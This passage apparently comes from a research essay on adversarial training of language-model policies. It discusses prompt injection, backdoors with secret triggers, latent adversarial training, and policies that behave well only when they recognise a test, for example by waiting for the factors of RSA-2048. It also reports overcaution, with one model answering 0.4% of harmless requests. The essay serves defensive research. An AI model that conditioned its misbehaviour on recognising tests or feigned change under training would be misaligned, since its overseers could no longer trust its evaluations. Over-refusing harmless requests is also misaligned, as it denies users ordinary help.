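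*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) shows how misleading fixed attacks can be. It compares two defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model is supposed to process. One trains the model to give the same output with and without the hidden instructions, and the other trains it to have the same internal activations just before it answers.

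For GPT-OSS-20B, injections from one fixed benchmark got past the output defence 4.4% of the time and the activation defence 29.6%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against the output defence and 37.0% against the activation defence, which reversed the ranking. On a small Gemma 4 model, both defences blocked nearly all the fixed attacks, but both failed against a new attacker. The adversarial prompts that Jagadeesh and colleagues used to test beneficial traits were also fixed in advance, so a trained attacker might find larger weaknesses in that model too.

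### Attacking descriptions and internal states

Some situations are impossible to write down in full, such as a future event that nobody can predict in detail. Christiano therefore proposed relaxing the attacker's task so that it only has to describe a situation in which the policy would behave unacceptably. He required that it still be fairly easy for a policy to behave acceptably under every permitted description, and that if the policy would fail under one, the attacker can easily find such a description.

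Hubinger suggests weighting each description $\alpha$ by how likely it is to come true in deployment. The attacker then maximizes

$$P(\alpha)\,P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha),$$

which is the probability that the description comes true and the policy behaves unacceptably. This can't exceed the policy's total probability of unacceptable behaviour, and it equals the total if the description covers every case where the policy fails. The difficulty lies in estimating the second factor, since nobody can run the policy on an input that doesn't exist. An accurate reward model doesn't help with this, because it needs an output to score. Hubinger concludes that developers would need to understand the policy's internal workings well enough to predict what it would do.

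Latent adversarial training is a more practical relative of this idea. Instead of describing a situation, the attacker directly changes the policy's internal activations. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns a prompt into activations, and $h$ the part that turns activations into an output. In the targeted version, which Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes a bad output $\tilde y$ likely:

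$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(h(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the network gives the second output a high probability. Developers then keep $\delta$ in place and train the weights to produce a good output anyway.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models with planted backdoors, which made them help with harmful requests only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. They trained the models without the trigger, then added it to prompts and scored the responses with a reward model for safety. One model's average score with the trigger was −12.9 before this training. Ordinary preference training raised it to −8.7, and adding latent attacks raised it to 2.7. In the least successful case, the score with the trigger rose from −4.6 to about 0. The trigger still had some effect on that model, which scored 3.9 without it.

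Of these experiments, this one is closest to the problem of hidden proxy goals, because the training removed much of a bad behaviour without reproducing the situation that triggered it. But the researchers knew roughly what the bad behaviour was and had examples of harmful text to use as $\tilde y$. If developers didn't know the proxy, they could use outputs that an accurate reward model scores poorly as $\tilde y$, but they would have to guess which of these the proxy would lead to.

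The method can also make a model overcautious. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested it as an alternative to self-play, the share of harmless requests that Llama 3.1-8B answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 94.8% to 55.2%, while self-play left both models at about 95%. Perhaps the attacks create internal states that no real prompt would produce, which would violate Christiano's first condition. The amount of computation required is a smaller obstacle. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces it by searching for attacks on a simplified model that keeps the most important neurons.

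### Policies that recognize a test

A policy could make its bad behaviour depend on something an attacker can't produce. Christiano's example is the factors of RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Nobody has published the factors, but anyone who sees them can check them by multiplying. A policy that misbehaved only after seeing the correct factors would pass every test until someone published them. The date would be a simpler signal, but an attacker can fake it.

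Training can also make this problem worse. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in which adversarial training sometimes strengthened a backdoor triggered by signs that the year was 2024.

A small calculation shows how training could teach a policy when to behave well. Suppose it misbehaves on an adversarial prompt only if it takes the prompt for real use, which has probability $t$, and then acts on an inclination to misbehave, which has probability $b$. It loses reward with probability $bt$. If $b=\sigma(u)$ and $t=\sigma(v)$, the policy gradient changes the two underlying numbers at the rates

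$$\dot u=-bt(1-b),\qquad \dot v=-bt(1-t).$$

If the policy starts with a strong inclination, $b=0.99$, and takes half of the adversarial prompts for real, $t=0.5$, then $v$ at first changes 50 times as fast as $u$. When misbehaviour on the adversarial prompts has fallen from about 50% to 1%, the inclination has only dropped from 99% to 98.9%. Nearly all the improvement comes from recognizing adversarial prompts. If the starting values are swapped, so that the inclination is weaker and the policy takes almost every adversarial prompt for real, training removes the inclination instead.

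This toy model assumes that the policy can learn to recognize adversarial prompts without mistaking more real prompts for adversarial ones. If the two look alike, the policy will make this mistake and behave well in real use too. The realism of the adversarial prompts therefore matters as much as the number of failures they expose.

After Shah, Brinkmann and Angell applied their activation defence to harmful requests, they found a single direction in the model's activations that controlled refusal. Subtracting it made the defended model comply again. Training seems to have added a mechanism for refusal without removing the model's ability to do harm. That may be enough to stop an outside attacker, but the model's good behaviour then depends on what activates that mechanism.

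*Why "training against scheming" is hard* (2025) lists four ways in which training a model not to scheme could fail. The training situations may be too narrow, pressure from other goals may be too strong, the model may exploit an imperfect reward model, or it may only pretend to have changed. An accurate reward model removes the third problem. Adversarial prompts are meant to fix the narrow training situations, but a policy that recognizes these prompts may still behave differently elsewhere.

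### Testing with a held-out attacker

Defenders of adversarial training can reply that it is worthwhile even if it misses some failures. Each round rules out any goal that would have lost much reward on the new prompts. If developers keep the old prompts in training, the set of goals that fit can only shrink. Ziegler and colleagues' results give this some support. Passages that fooled their final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of the remaining failures were old ones rather than new ones created by training.

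The size of the remaining set is harder to judge, because a policy may have learned to resist particular attackers. Developers can check this by keeping one attacker out of training, preferably one that uses a different method. After the last round, they run it against the original and trained policies with the same time and computing power, and compare the largest gaps it finds. If the attackers used in training now fail but the held-out one does as well as before, the policy has learned to resist those attackers, and its goal may not have changed.

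In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, classifiers trained only on the first two kinds of attack took longer to break with the word-replacement tool than the original classifier did, so their training had helped against a method they had not seen. But while contractors attacking the later classifiers mostly found borderline injuries, the researchers, who used different tricks, still found direct ones. Failure to find a large gap is therefore weak evidence that the gap is small, unless the attacker is strong.

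To guard against a policy that recognizes tests, developers could also check whether it can distinguish the held-out attacker's prompts from real use. For example, they could train a probe on the policy's activations to classify the two. If the probe separates them easily, the policy may be able to as well, and good behaviour on those prompts is weaker evidence of good behaviour in deployment. Even a strong attacker with realistic prompts would find no gap in a policy that seeks the grader's approval and correctly predicts an accurate reward model's scores.
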